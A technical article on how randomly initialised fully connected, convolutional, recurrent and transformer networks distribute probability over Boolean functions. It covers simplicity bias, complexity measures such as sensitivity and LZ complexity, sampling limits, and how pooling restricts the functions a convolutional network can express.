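# Priors over Boolean functions in convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

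## Random networks as distributions over Boolean functions

An artificial neural network maps inputs to outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. It multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit examples. Even before training, the network computes some function, and a new random draw of the weights will often produce a different one. Drawing the weights many times and counting how often each function appears gives a probability distribution over functions.

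Boolean functions make this distribution easy to study. A Boolean function on n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n binary strings of length n. Listing its outputs in numerical order of the inputs gives a binary string of length 2^n, the truth table, which uniquely identifies the function. Each entry can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. On 5 bits there are 32 inputs and 2^32 functions, about 4.3 billion. On 7 bits, the size used in most of the early experiments, there are 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, so sampling can reach only a tiny fraction of them.

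### The prior and the uniform baseline

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For instance, doubling every weight in a network with a single unit and no threshold term does not change the function, because the output depends only on whether the weighted sum is above zero.

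The prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, before any training. Written as an integral over all weight settings θ, with p(θ) the distribution from which the weights come:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

The bracketed term is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the integral measures the share of weight space, weighted by p(θ), where the network computes f. P(f) depends on the network's architecture and on p(θ), but not on data. How closely trained networks follow P(f) is a separate empirical question.

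The natural baseline is the uniform distribution, under which every function is equally likely. A function on 7 bits has 128 possible inputs, so each function has probability 2^-128, about 3 × 10^-39. Drawing from this distribution is the same as tossing a fair coin to choose the output for each input, and the typical result has no pattern. Patterns are rare because fewer than 2^100 computer programs are shorter than 100 bits, so such programs can print fewer than one in 2^28 (about 270 million) of the 2^128 truth tables. A network has a simplicity bias if its prior gives simple functions far more probability than the uniform distribution does.

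### Measures of complexity

The most general measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints its truth table. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so researchers use substitutes.

The substitute that Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on most is Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a compression method of 1976. The method reads the truth table from left to right and cuts it into words, each word being the longest stretch that could be copied from earlier in the string plus one new symbol. If W is the number of words and W′ the number when the string is read backwards, then for a string of length N = 2^n

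K(f) = log2(N) × (W + W′) / 2

with K(f) = log2(N) for a string of all zeros or all ones. On 7 bits, log2(N) is 7. The string 0101… splits into three words (0, then 1, then a long copy), which gives it a complexity of 21.

A second measure is the size of the smallest sum-of-products expression for f, which is an OR of ANDs of input bits and negated input bits. Size is the number of operators and operands. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) could compute this measure only for strings of length up to 10, because the computation needed to find the minimum grows exponentially.

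Label entropy is cheaper. If p is the fraction of inputs to which f assigns 1, then

H(f) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is 0 for a constant function and 1 when exactly half of the outputs are ones. It depends only on the fraction of ones in the truth table, not on their arrangement.

The remaining measures look at neighbours, meaning inputs that differ in a single bit. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs that have at least one neighbour with a different output. The sensitivity of f at an input x, s(f, x), is the number of single-bit flips of x that change the output. Averaging over all inputs gives the average sensitivity, and dividing by n gives the normalized sensitivity:

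S(f) = (1 / (n 2^n)) × Σ s(f, x), summed over all 2^n inputs x

S(f) is the chance that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. Under the uniform baseline it is close to 1/2, since the outputs at neighbouring inputs are independent coin tosses; on 7 bits its standard deviation is about 0.024. The sensitivity profile gives more detail by counting the inputs with sensitivity 0, with sensitivity 1, and so on. Valle Pérez and colleagues also used a "generalization complexity", which is S(f) plus the chance that flipping two random bits changes the output.

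A k-sparse function, or k-junta, depends on at most k of its n input bits. Flipping any other bit does not change the output, so the function's normalized sensitivity is at most k/n.

### Four functions on which the measures disagree

Four functions on 7 bits illustrate these definitions. The constant function always gives the same output. A dictator copies one fixed input bit. MAJORITY gives 1 when ones outnumber zeros, and PARITY gives 1 when the number of ones is even. The values below follow from the definitions.

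| Function | Normalized sensitivity | Label entropy | Critical sample ratio | LZ complexity | Smallest sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | no variables |
| Dictator | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 1 | 1 | 21 or 28 | one variable |
| MAJORITY | 0.3125 | 1 | 0.547 | 70 | 35 products of 4 variables |
| PARITY | 1 | 1 | 1 | 91 | 64 products of 7 variables |

For seven-bit MAJORITY, a single flip can change the output only at the 70 inputs with three or four ones. At each of these, exactly four flips change the output, so 280 of the 128 × 7 = 896 possible flips do, a fraction of 0.3125. MAJORITY therefore has sensitivity 4 at 70 inputs and 0 at the other 58, whereas a dictator has sensitivity 1 at every input and PARITY has sensitivity 7 at every input.

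The dictator function has maximum entropy because half of its outputs are ones, yet it is among the simplest functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues use it as their example of why entropy is a weak measure of complexity. The critical sample ratio is also a weak measure here. Every input of a dictator has one neighbour with a different output, so the ratio takes its maximum value. This is higher than the ratio for MAJORITY, although MAJORITY is more complex by sensitivity, LZ complexity and sum of products.

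PARITY is harder to classify. It has the highest possible sensitivity, and no function on 7 bits needs more products, because no two of its 64 inputs with output 1 are neighbours and so no two products can merge. But a very short program can compute it by adding the bits and checking whether the total is even, and a formula that may use exclusive-or can compute it with six operators and a negation. Its LZ complexity is between these extremes. A network design that often produced PARITY would therefore look biased towards complexity when measured by sensitivity and towards simplicity when measured by program length.

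The dictator has two entries because its LZ complexity depends on which bit it copies. The value is 21 for the first or last bit and 28 for any bit in the middle, though these functions differ only in how the bits are numbered. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the measure depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function, and judge the effect negligible for simple orderings.

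Such disagreements are less common among the functions that random networks produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that LZ complexity, entropy, sum-of-products size, generalization complexity and critical sample ratio all correlate on functions from 10^8 draws of a fully connected network. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlates significantly with three other measures for random transformers and for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The choice of measure therefore seldom affects a broad trend, though it often affects claims about a particular function such as PARITY.

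### The exponential bound

The central theoretical claim about the prior is an upper limit on the probability of any function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b)

Here K(f) is a computable complexity measure such as LZ, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Each additional bit of complexity lowers the bound by a constant factor. Valle Pérez and colleagues took the bound from work on general input-output maps by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, who had tested it on systems such as RNA folding and option pricing.

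An upper bound on P(f), the probability that a random network computes the function f, follows from algorithmic information theory. Given the network's layout and weight distribution, one could in principle compute P(f) for every function and assign each a codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits, with shorter codewords for likelier functions. The description of the network together with the codeword is a program that prints f, so the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is at most −log2 P(f) plus the length of the network's description. Therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant). The constant matters little if the network is easy to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it is, because the information needed to specify a reasonable architecture grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs n, while the truth table of a typical function needs 2^n bits. They also require that the map from weights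 to functions be nonlinear, that many weight settings lead to each function, that there be many possible functions, and that the map not mainly generate pseudorandom strings, which a compressor would wrongly score as complex.

*Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) describes several limits of the bound. The proof covers only Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large. LZ complexity works in its place empirically, but the reason is not fully understood. The bound also does not show that a network is biased, only that any strong bias must be towards simplicity. Because it is only an upper bound, some simple functions may still hardly ever occur. It depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

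### What fully connected networks do on 7 bits

In a fully connected network every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled one with 7 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. The hidden units were ReLUs, which pass positive sums through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. When the researchers ranked the functions by how often they turned up, the frequencies followed Zipf's law,

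P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

where r is the rank. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, against 3 × 10^-39 under the uniform baseline. Extended over all 2^128 functions it implies a spread of about 39 orders of magnitude, though that figure is an extrapolation, since even the largest sample, 10^10 draws, can show only about the first ten. Every function with a high probability had a low LZ complexity, and replacing Gaussian weights with uniform ones, or changing their variance, made very little difference.

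Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a result for the simplest network, the perceptron, which is a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. They showed that, for a perceptron with n-bit inputs and no threshold term, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, provided that positive and negative weights are equally likely. The proof fixes the magnitudes of the weights and varies their signs. Each of the 2^n sign patterns gives a different count, so each count has probability 2^-n. On 7 bits, the all-zero function therefore has probability 1/128, whereas 128 fair coin tosses would produce it with probability 2^-128. The seven functions that output 1 on exactly one input have a combined probability of 1/128. A count of 64 also has probability 1/128, but far more functions have that count, so each is much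 less likely on average.

This bias is towards low entropy, which is a crude measure of simplicity, but there is also a bias towards simple functions among those with equal entropy. Of all the functions with 64 ones that a perceptron with Gaussian weights produced, the seven most frequent were the seven dictators. The same paper proves that, for infinitely wide networks without threshold terms, adding a ReLU layer never weakens the bias towards low entropy. In practice, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches 1/2 as layers are added, so a very deep ReLU network of this kind almost always computes a constant function.

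Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give the current account of how strong the bias toward simple functions must be to offset the larger number of complex ones. They drew 10^8 samples from networks with 7-bit inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units, and grouped the resulting functions by complexity. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a prior that falls as 2^(−K) cancels this growth and spreads probability evenly over all levels of complexity. They observed a nearly even spread in networks with tanh units, which use a smooth S-shaped function, when the spread of the weights was at its standard value of 1.

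With a weight spread of 8, most draws from the same networks gave complex functions. The simplest functions were still an estimated 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this weaker bias could not offset the far greater number of complex functions. A prior can therefore fall exponentially with complexity and still produce mostly complex functions if the exponent is too small. In the supplement to that paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues prove that tanh networks with weights in this "chaotic" range have a uniform prior in the limit of infinite depth. The prior of ReLU networks barely changed with the spread of the weights.

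Fully connected ReLU networks on 7 bits therefore serve as the benchmark. Their prior falls with LZ complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, and it hardly depends on the choice of weight distribution. They are unusual by current standards, since they treat every input bit alike and build in no notion of position or order. Convolutional networks apply one small filter at every position of the input, and many then pool the results. LSTMs take the input one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers let each position draw on all the others through attention. The bound, under which P(f) falls exponentially with complexity, allows these architectures to differ in the constants a and b. But it applies only where a bias exists, and it does not determine which of the many simple functions, such as a dictator or PARITY, a given design will favour. Both the existence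 of a bias and the functions it favours need evidence from each architecture separately.

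## How the distribution is estimated from samples

The prior P(f) is an integral over all possible weights. Exact results exist only for special cases such as the perceptron, so researchers otherwise estimate the prior by simulation. They choose an architecture, an encoding of the input bits and a weight distribution. They then sample the weights many times, run each network on the inputs, and either count how often each function appears or compute a complexity measure for each network.

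### From a weight draw to a function

The network must be large enough to represent the functions of interest. If no setting of the weights produces f, then P(f) is zero, and f is absent from a sample because the network cannot compute it, not because the network is biased toward other functions it can compute. For fully connected networks, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues prove that l hidden layers of width n + 2^(n−1−log2 l) + 1 are enough to express every Boolean function on n bits. With 7 bits and two hidden layers, this width is 7 + 32 + 1 = 40, which matches the network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled.

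The encoding can also affect the prior. If the bits enter a perceptron without a threshold term as 0 and 1, the weighted sum for the all-zero string is zero. The output there is therefore always 0, which is why the number of ones in the perceptron theorem is at most 2^n − 1. If the bits enter as −1 and +1, flipping every bit flips the sign of the sum, so the perceptron outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Its label entropy is always 1, and the bias towards low entropy disappears.

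LSTMs and transformers read the string as a sequence, with each bit replaced by a list of numbers called an embedding. A transformer also needs information about each bit's position. In their Xavier experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the bit and position embeddings at random from a standard normal distribution. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues used fixed position vectors built from sine waves in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). In both studies the transformer reads one extra symbol, and its output at that symbol gives the function's value.

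Most researchers draw each weight independently from a uniform or Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a spread that varies greatly between studies. They must also decide how to handle threshold terms, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that adding a random threshold to a perceptron significantly strengthens its bias towards low entropy.

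For short strings, the researcher runs the network on all 2^n inputs, converts each output to 0 or 1 according to its sign, and records the results as a truth table. If a function f appears c times in M draws, the estimate of P(f) is c/M.

### Individual functions and complexity histograms

Many studies do not count functions. They compute the complexity of each sampled network and plot a histogram of the results. The height of the histogram at complexity c is

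H(c) = Σ P(f), summed over all functions f with complexity c

The height of the bar at complexity c equals the number of functions with that complexity multiplied by their average probability. A tall bar can therefore mean that each function in it is likely, or that there are many of them.

Different priors over two-bit functions can have the same sensitivity histogram. Of the 16 functions, the two constants have normalized sensitivity 0, and PARITY and its negation have sensitivity 1. The other twelve have sensitivity 1/2. Four of these copy or negate a single bit, and eight, such as AND, give one input a different output from the other three. Under the uniform baseline, the histogram has heights 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Suppose a network never computes the eight AND-like functions, gives each of the four single-bit functions probability 3/16, and matches the baseline on the other four. Its histogram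 is then identical to the baseline's, though its prior is very different.

Dividing a network's histogram by the baseline's removes the effect of the number of functions:

H(c) / H_uniform(c) = (average P(f) at complexity c) × 2^(2^n)

The ratio measures how many times likelier an average function of complexity c is than it would be under the baseline. It does not show how the probability is divided among functions of equal complexity, so a sensitivity histogram cannot distinguish a dictator from other functions with the same average sensitivity.

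For functions on 7 bits, a normalized sensitivity of 0.25 is more than ten standard deviations below the baseline's average. If a sizeable share of random networks falls below 0.25, functions with sensitivity that low must be heavily over-represented on average. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this argument to infer a bias from sensitivity histograms that lie below 1/2.

A histogram concentrated on complex functions does not rule out a simplicity bias. The tanh networks with a weight spread of 8 are an example. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 paper, write the histogram as P(K) to distinguish it from P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied depth. The share of high-complexity functions was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a perceptron. They suggest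 this is most likely because the larger network can express more functions. As they added more layers, up to eight, expressivity hardly changed and the histogram moved back towards simple functions.

| Study | Networks | Bits | Networks drawn | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | 7 | 10^6 to 10^10 | P(f) against rank and complexity; complexity histograms by depth |
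| Mingard, Skalse and colleagues | Perceptrons and ReLU networks | Any n in the proofs | Proofs and samples | Distribution of the number of ones; average P(f) for each number |
| Mingard, Rees and colleagues | Fully connected, tanh and ReLU | 7 | 10^8 | P(f) and the LZ histogram P(K) |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Transformers, LSTMs and other recurrent networks | 5 to 200 | 75 to 1,000 per setting; 200,000 on 7 bits | Histograms of sensitivity and three other measures; P(f) for PARITY on 5 bits only |
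| Kövér and colleagues | Transformers | 100 | 500 per weight scheme | Sensitivity profiles; histograms of average sensitivity |

The evidence on LSTMs and transformers consists almost entirely of histograms, while the best evidence on fully connected networks concerns individual functions. A claim such as "P(f) falls exponentially with complexity" therefore has direct support only for fully connected networks.

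### The detection limit

If a function has probability p, the chance that it never appears in M draws is (1 − p)^M. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/M, or about 3/M. An unseen function therefore has a probability below about 3/M, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to a function chosen before the sampling, not to all unseen functions at once, because if many functions have probabilities near 3/M, about one in twenty of them will be missing by chance.

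The limit matters most in comparisons with the uniform baseline. To show that a function is rarer than the baseline predicts, 3/M must be smaller than 2^(−2^n), and the number of draws needed quickly becomes infeasible as n grows.

| Bits | Inputs in the truth table | Number of functions | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 768 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | about 200,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
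| 7 | 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 5.4 × 10^308 |

On 7 bits, then, sampling can show that a function is over-represented but never that it is under-represented. This limit applies even on 5 bits, in the only function-level count by Bhattamishra and colleagues. They drew 10 million transformers and found none that computed PARITY, whereas about one in 30,000 of their small LSTMs did. PARITY therefore has a probability below 3 × 10^-7 in transformers. Its probability under the uniform baseline is 2.3 × 10^-10, so it could still be up to about 1,300 times likelier in a random transformer than in a random truth table. The sample shows that PARITY is much rarer in transformers than in LSTMs, but not whether it is rarer in transformers than under the baseline.

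Sampling overestimates the probability of very rare functions that do appear. The smallest non-zero estimate from M draws is 1/M, so a function with a true probability of 10^-20 that appears once in 10^8 draws is estimated at 10^-8. Valle Pérez and colleagues show that such functions form an artificial floor in a plot of probability against complexity, and that the floor drops as the sample grows from 10^6 to 10^8. They usually remove functions seen only once.

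These rare functions can hold most of the probability. If the Zipf law from the 7-bit experiments holds far beyond the observed range, the functions seen in 10^8 draws have a combined probability of only about 17%. A plot of P(f) from these samples is therefore accurate for the most common functions but gives little information about the rest. For functions too rare to count, Valle Pérez and colleagues approximate the probability with a Gaussian process, a distribution that describes the outputs of infinitely wide networks.

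Histograms avoid much of this difficulty because every sampled network adds to a bar, even if its function never appears again. A few hundred networks can give a usable histogram for functions on 20 bits, whereas counting how often each function appears could estimate the probabilities of only the few that recur, such as the constant functions.

### Sampling the inputs as well

A truth table doubles in length with each added bit, reaching 1,048,576 entries on 20 bits and about 10^30 on 100 bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore estimate sensitivity from a sample of 10,000 strings whenever the input is longer than 10 bits. For each sampled string, they need the network's output on the string and on its n neighbours. On 20 bits this takes 210,000 evaluations per network, a fifth of the full table.

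Each string contributes a value between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the mean over 10,000 strings is at most 0.005, whatever the length of the input. This error is small compared with the difference between a strongly biased network's average and the baseline of 0.5.

Sampling does not identify the function, and it usually misses behaviour that occurs on only a few strings. For example, a function on 20 bits that outputs 1 on a single string looks constant unless the sample includes that string or one of its 20 neighbours, which happens about 18% of the time. On 100 bits, nearly all random strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a function that outputs 1 only when at least 80 bits are ones would also look constant. Its true average sensitivity is close to zero, so the estimated average is still accurate, but the sample cannot show that the function depends on its input.

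The same caution applies to the sensitivity profiles that Kövér and colleagues estimate from sampled 100-bit strings. These profiles can show that low-sensitivity strings are common, but they can't rule out high-sensitivity strings. If a sensitivity value doesn't appear in a sample of 10,000 strings, the 3/M rule implies that fewer than about 0.03% of all 100-bit strings have that value, which could still be more than 10^26 strings.

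The baseline for a profile is a function drawn uniformly from all functions on N bits. Each neighbour of a string then has a different output from the string with probability 1/2, so the expected number of strings with sensitivity s is the binomial coefficient "N choose s". On 7 bits the expected profile is 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1. The expected number of strings with sensitivity 0 is one at any length, and Kövér and colleagues note that for long inputs the chance of at least one is about 63%. In a sample of 10,000 strings of 100 bits, the strings would have sensitivities near 50 and practically never 0.

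### The 2022 comparison of LSTMs and transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues carried out the main comparison of sequence models. They sampled transformers of the encoder type, in which every position can attend to every other, and three kinds of recurrent network, with most of the reported results coming from LSTMs. They used four weight schemes:

- Uniform: every weight and threshold comes from the interval [−10, 10].
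- Gaussian: every weight and threshold comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.
- Xavier normal: weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of hidden units.
- Xavier uniform: weights come from an interval that depends on d, and thresholds are zero. The paper gives the interval as −√d to √d, probably a misprint, since the standard range for a square weight matrix is ±√(3/d).

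For each setting of depth and width, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks, depending on how much computation was needed. Most of the main results concern 20-bit strings, though they tried lengths from 5 to 200. If none of 1,000 sampled networks has a sensitivity in a given range, the probability of that range is below about 0.3%. With 75 networks the limit rises to 4%, so the tails of some of these histograms are poorly known.

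A separate study used full truth tables on 7 bits and sampled 200,000 networks with uniform weights, divided equally among depths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers and widths of 8, 32, 64, 256 and 768. The researchers computed each network's sensitivity, label entropy, critical sample ratio and smallest sum-of-products size. They also compared sum-of-products size using 50,000 samples from a four-layer transformer and a one-layer LSTM, both of width 64. They found that sensitivity rises with depth in both architectures, so the transformer's extra layers probably make it look more complex than it would at equal depth.

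### Weight scale and pooling

The four schemes differ greatly in scale. At width 256, Xavier normal weights have a standard deviation of 0.0625. The standard deviation is 160 times larger under the Gaussian scheme and about 92 times larger under the uniform scheme. Kövér and colleagues also used a uniform, a Gaussian and two Xavier schemes, but their uniform weights come from [−1, 1] and their Gaussian weights have standard deviation 1, so the uniform and Gaussian schemes in the two studies differ in scale by a factor of ten.

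In a ReLU network without threshold terms, as in a single unit, doubling every weight leaves the function unchanged. In other designs, doubling the weights can change it. An LSTM controls its memory with gates that take values between 0 and 1, and large weights push these values close to either end. In a transformer, attention scores are products of two weighted sums, so doubling the weights quadruples the scores if the inputs stay the same. The network then turns the scores into shares by exponentiating and normalizing them. Scores of 1 and 2 give shares of 27% and 73%, whereas scores of 4 and 8 give 2% and 98%, so attention falls almost entirely on one position.

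Sampling weights uniformly from a box measures how much of the box each kind of function occupies, while Xavier sampling describes the networks from which training usually starts. The weights that training produces may not match either distribution. When Valle Pérez and colleagues measured weights after training on image data, the variance was about a tenth of what they had assumed for their prior. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that LSTMs have low sensitivity under Xavier weights but much higher sensitivity under the two wide schemes.

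A histogram that pools networks of many sizes is an average of the histograms for the individual settings, weighted by how many networks the researchers drew from each. Suppose that narrow transformers had sensitivities near 0.3 and wide ones near 0.05. The pooled histogram would have two peaks, and its mean would lie between them, where there were hardly any networks. Replacing some narrow settings with wide ones would lower the mean without any change in the architecture. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the sensitivity of random transformers falls with width, while that of LSTMs hardly does, so a grid with more wide networks would widen the gap in mean sensitivity between the two architectures.

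The comparison at a fixed size, with two layers and a width of 256, is easier to interpret than the pooled one. Kövér and colleagues chose depth, number of attention heads, head size and feedforward width at random for every network. That makes 240 possible combinations for 500 networks per weight scheme, or about two networks per combination. Their samples can show that a pattern holds across many sizes of transformer, but they include too few networks of each size to separate the effect of one size from another.

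## Convolution and pooling

A convolutional network applies one small filter at every position of the input. This can rule out most Boolean functions whatever the distribution of the weights, and on 7 bits the remaining functions can be counted. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a function count for random convolutional networks on bit strings like the one Valle Pérez and colleagues made for fully connected networks. The nearest recent work, *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025), analyses random networks as Boolean functions, but its networks are not convolutional and consist of spiking units, which communicate by discrete pulses. The counts and probabilities given here for 7-bit strings are therefore derived from the definitions. The published evidence comes from images and from the theory of very wide networks.

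### Filters and pooling on a bit string

A filter of width w consists of w weights and usually a threshold term. At each position it multiplies the w bits in its window by the weights, adds the products and the threshold term, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. It then moves along by a fixed number of positions, called the stride. The outputs at all positions form a feature map. A layer usually has many filters, and each filter's feature map is a channel.

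A filter of width 2 with weights 1 and −1 and no threshold term computes ReLU(a − b) on a window ab, which is 1 for the window 10 and 0 for the other three. On the string 0110100, with stride one, the feature map is 0010100, since the window 10 starts at the third and fifth positions. The window at the seventh position needs an eighth bit, which is the first bit of the string under wraparound padding and 0 under zero padding. Without padding, the filter stops at the sixth position.

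Weight sharing means that the filter has the same weights at every position. A fully connected layer from 7 inputs to 7 outputs has 49 weights. A locally connected layer of width 2, with separate weights at each position, has 14, and a convolution of the same width has 2. With wraparound padding and stride one, sharing also makes the layer equivariant, which means that rotating the string by one place rotates the feature map by one place. A filter that detects the pattern 10 maps 0011010 to 0001010, and it maps the rotated string 0001101 to 0000101.

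Pooling reduces part of a feature map to one number. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026) describes it as a window that slides over the map with its own stride and returns the maximum or the average of the values inside, and reports that practitioners use the maximum more often. Global pooling has one window that covers every position, so each channel contributes a single number. For the string 0110100, global max pooling gives 1 and global average pooling gives 3/7, and every rotation of the string gives the same values. The alternative to global pooling is a flattened readout, in which the final layer has a separate weight for every position in every channel.

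### How many functions survive pooling

With filters of width one, each position depends on a single bit. Suppose a channel has the value u where the bit is 0 and v where it is 1. After global max pooling, the channel gives u on the all-zero string, v on the all-ones string and the larger of the two on the other 126 strings. Later layers cannot distinguish those 126 strings, because they produce identical pooled values in every channel. The network can therefore compute at most 2^3 = 8 functions: the two constants, AND, OR, the negations of AND and OR, the function that gives 1 on mixed strings, and its negation. None has a normalized sensitivity above 1/32.

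Global average pooling keeps more information. If the string has k ones, the channel gives u + (k/7)(v − u), so the network's output depends only on k. Since k takes 8 values, the network can compute at most 2^8 = 256 functions, including PARITY and MAJORITY. A linear readout reduces this to 16 functions, including MAJORITY but not PARITY, because the pooled values lie on a straight line that the readout can cut only once. Adding a hidden dense layer of seven ReLU units after the pooling lets the network compute PARITY. Stacking more layers of width-one filters before the pooling does not raise either limit.

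A convolutional network with wraparound padding, stride one and global pooling gives the same output for a string and all its rotations, whatever its filter width or number of layers. Rotating the string rotates each layer's feature map by the same amount, and the pooling then discards the rotation. Since 7 is prime, every 7-bit string except the all-zero and all-ones strings has seven different rotations. This gives 2 + 126/7 = 20 rotation classes, so the network can express at most 2^20 = 1,048,576 functions, about one in 3 × 10^32 of the 2^128 Boolean functions on 7-bit strings.

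No dictator is in this set. For example, the dictator that copies the first bit gives 1 on 1000000 and 0 on its rotation 0100000. A rotation-invariant function that ignores one bit must ignore all seven, so it is constant. The prior of such a network therefore gives probability zero to every non-constant k-sparse function with k below 7.

The table gives the limits for a single convolutional layer with wraparound padding and stride one.

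| Filter width and readout | Groups of inputs it can separate | Most functions possible | MAJORITY | PARITY | Dictators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, global max | 3 | 8 | no | no | no |
| 1, global average | 8 | 256 | yes | with a hidden dense layer | no |
| 2, global max | 5 | 32 | no | no | no |
| 2, global average | 14 | 16,384 | yes | with a hidden dense layer | no |
| 7, global max or average | 20 | 2^20 | yes | yes | no |
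| 7, flattened | 128 | 2^128 | yes | yes | yes |

In the rows for width 2, max pooling records which two-bit windows occur in the string, and average pooling records how often each one occurs. Width 7 reaches the limit set by symmetry, because each channel can then respond only to one pattern and its rotations, and 20 such channels identify the string's rotation class. Several narrow layers can replace the wide one, since three layers of width 3 let one position depend on all seven bits.

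### The weight distribution inside the permitted set

The architecture determines which functions a network can compute, and the weight distribution determines the probability of each. One can calculate these probabilities exactly for the smallest pooled networks. One such network takes bits encoded as −1 and +1 and has many width-one filters with ReLU units, global pooling, a linear readout and no bias terms. Its weights are drawn independently from zero-mean Gaussian distributions.

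Let A be the network's output on the all-zero string and B its output on the all-ones string. A filter with a positive weight responds only to ones, so it contributes only to B, while a filter with a negative weight contributes only to A. With many channels, A and B are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution. Under max pooling, the output on every mixed string is A + B, because in each channel one of the two values is zero and the maximum is the other.

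The network computes the constant 1 if A and B are both positive and the constant 0 if both are negative, each with probability 1/4. If their signs differ, the mixed strings take the sign of whichever is larger in absolute value, which gives AND, OR and their two negations a probability of 1/8 each. The remaining two of the eight functions have probability zero, because they would need A + B to have the opposite sign to both A and B.

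Under average pooling, the output on a string with k ones is ((7 − k)A + kB)/7. The two constant functions again have probability 1/4 each, and the 14 functions that compare k with a cutoff share the remaining half. MAJORITY has a probability of about 4.5% and AND about 2.6%, compared with 3 × 10^-39 each under the uniform baseline.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) considers learning by guessing, where the expected number of draws needed to hit the target is one divided by the target's probability. In the average-pooled network, this is about 22 draws for MAJORITY. A dictator has probability zero in that network, so guessing never finds it.

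### Symmetry and measures of simplicity

A rotation-invariant function on 7 bits has a shorter program than a typical one. The program can store 20 bits, one for each class of inputs that are rotations of one another, and a short routine that expands them into the truth table, whereas a typical function needs 128 bits.

Restricting the uniform prior to rotation-invariant functions leaves the expected normalized sensitivity at exactly 1/2. Flipping a bit changes the number of ones, so it always moves a string into a different rotation class. If a fair coin toss sets each class's output, neighbouring strings therefore have different outputs with probability 1/2. The standard deviation of the sensitivity rises from about 0.024 to about 0.076. A histogram of sensitivities centred on 1/2 could still come from a network whose prior excludes all but one in 3 × 10^32 functions.

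The exponential bound on P(f) is only an upper limit, and a simple function's probability can be far below it. In pooled networks, for example, every dictator function has probability zero, while PARITY remains possible. Only sampling or a kernel calculation could determine how much probability deeper pooled networks give to PARITY.

### How a network recovers position

The limit of 2^20 functions depends on wraparound padding, stride one and global pooling. If any of these is missing, the output can depend on a bit's position.

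With zero padding, the network treats the ends of a string differently from its middle. For example, a filter of width 3 with weights −1, −1 and 1 gives 1 on the window 001 and 0 on every other window. On 0100000, the window centred on the first position includes a 0 from the padding, so it is 001 and max pooling gives 1. On 1000000, no window is 001, so max pooling gives 0. The network can therefore distinguish two strings that are rotations of each other.

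Deeper layers extend this to the middle positions. A filter with zero weights and a positive threshold term outputs the same positive value at every position. This value is missing beyond the two ends, so the next layer can mark the end positions, and each further layer can carry the mark inwards. With enough layers, the network can mark any position and combine the mark with the bit there to compute a dictator. If some setting of the weights gives a function with a clear margin at every input, small changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so its probability under Gaussian weights is above zero.

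Omitting the padding removes rotation symmetry more abruptly. Filters of width 3 shrink a string of 7 positions to 5, then 3, then 1. After three layers, pooling acts on a single value and changes nothing, so no rotation symmetry remains. A stride of two also breaks the symmetry, because a shift by one place moves some bits out of the positions where the filter stops.

A flattened readout is the most direct way to restore position information. A width-one filter that copies each bit, followed by a readout with one non-zero weight, computes a dictator function. Any function of a single bit is linear in that bit, so a network with width-one filters and no hidden dense layer is a perceptron with a threshold term and cannot compute PARITY. Filters of width 7 remove this limit, as the last row of the table shows.

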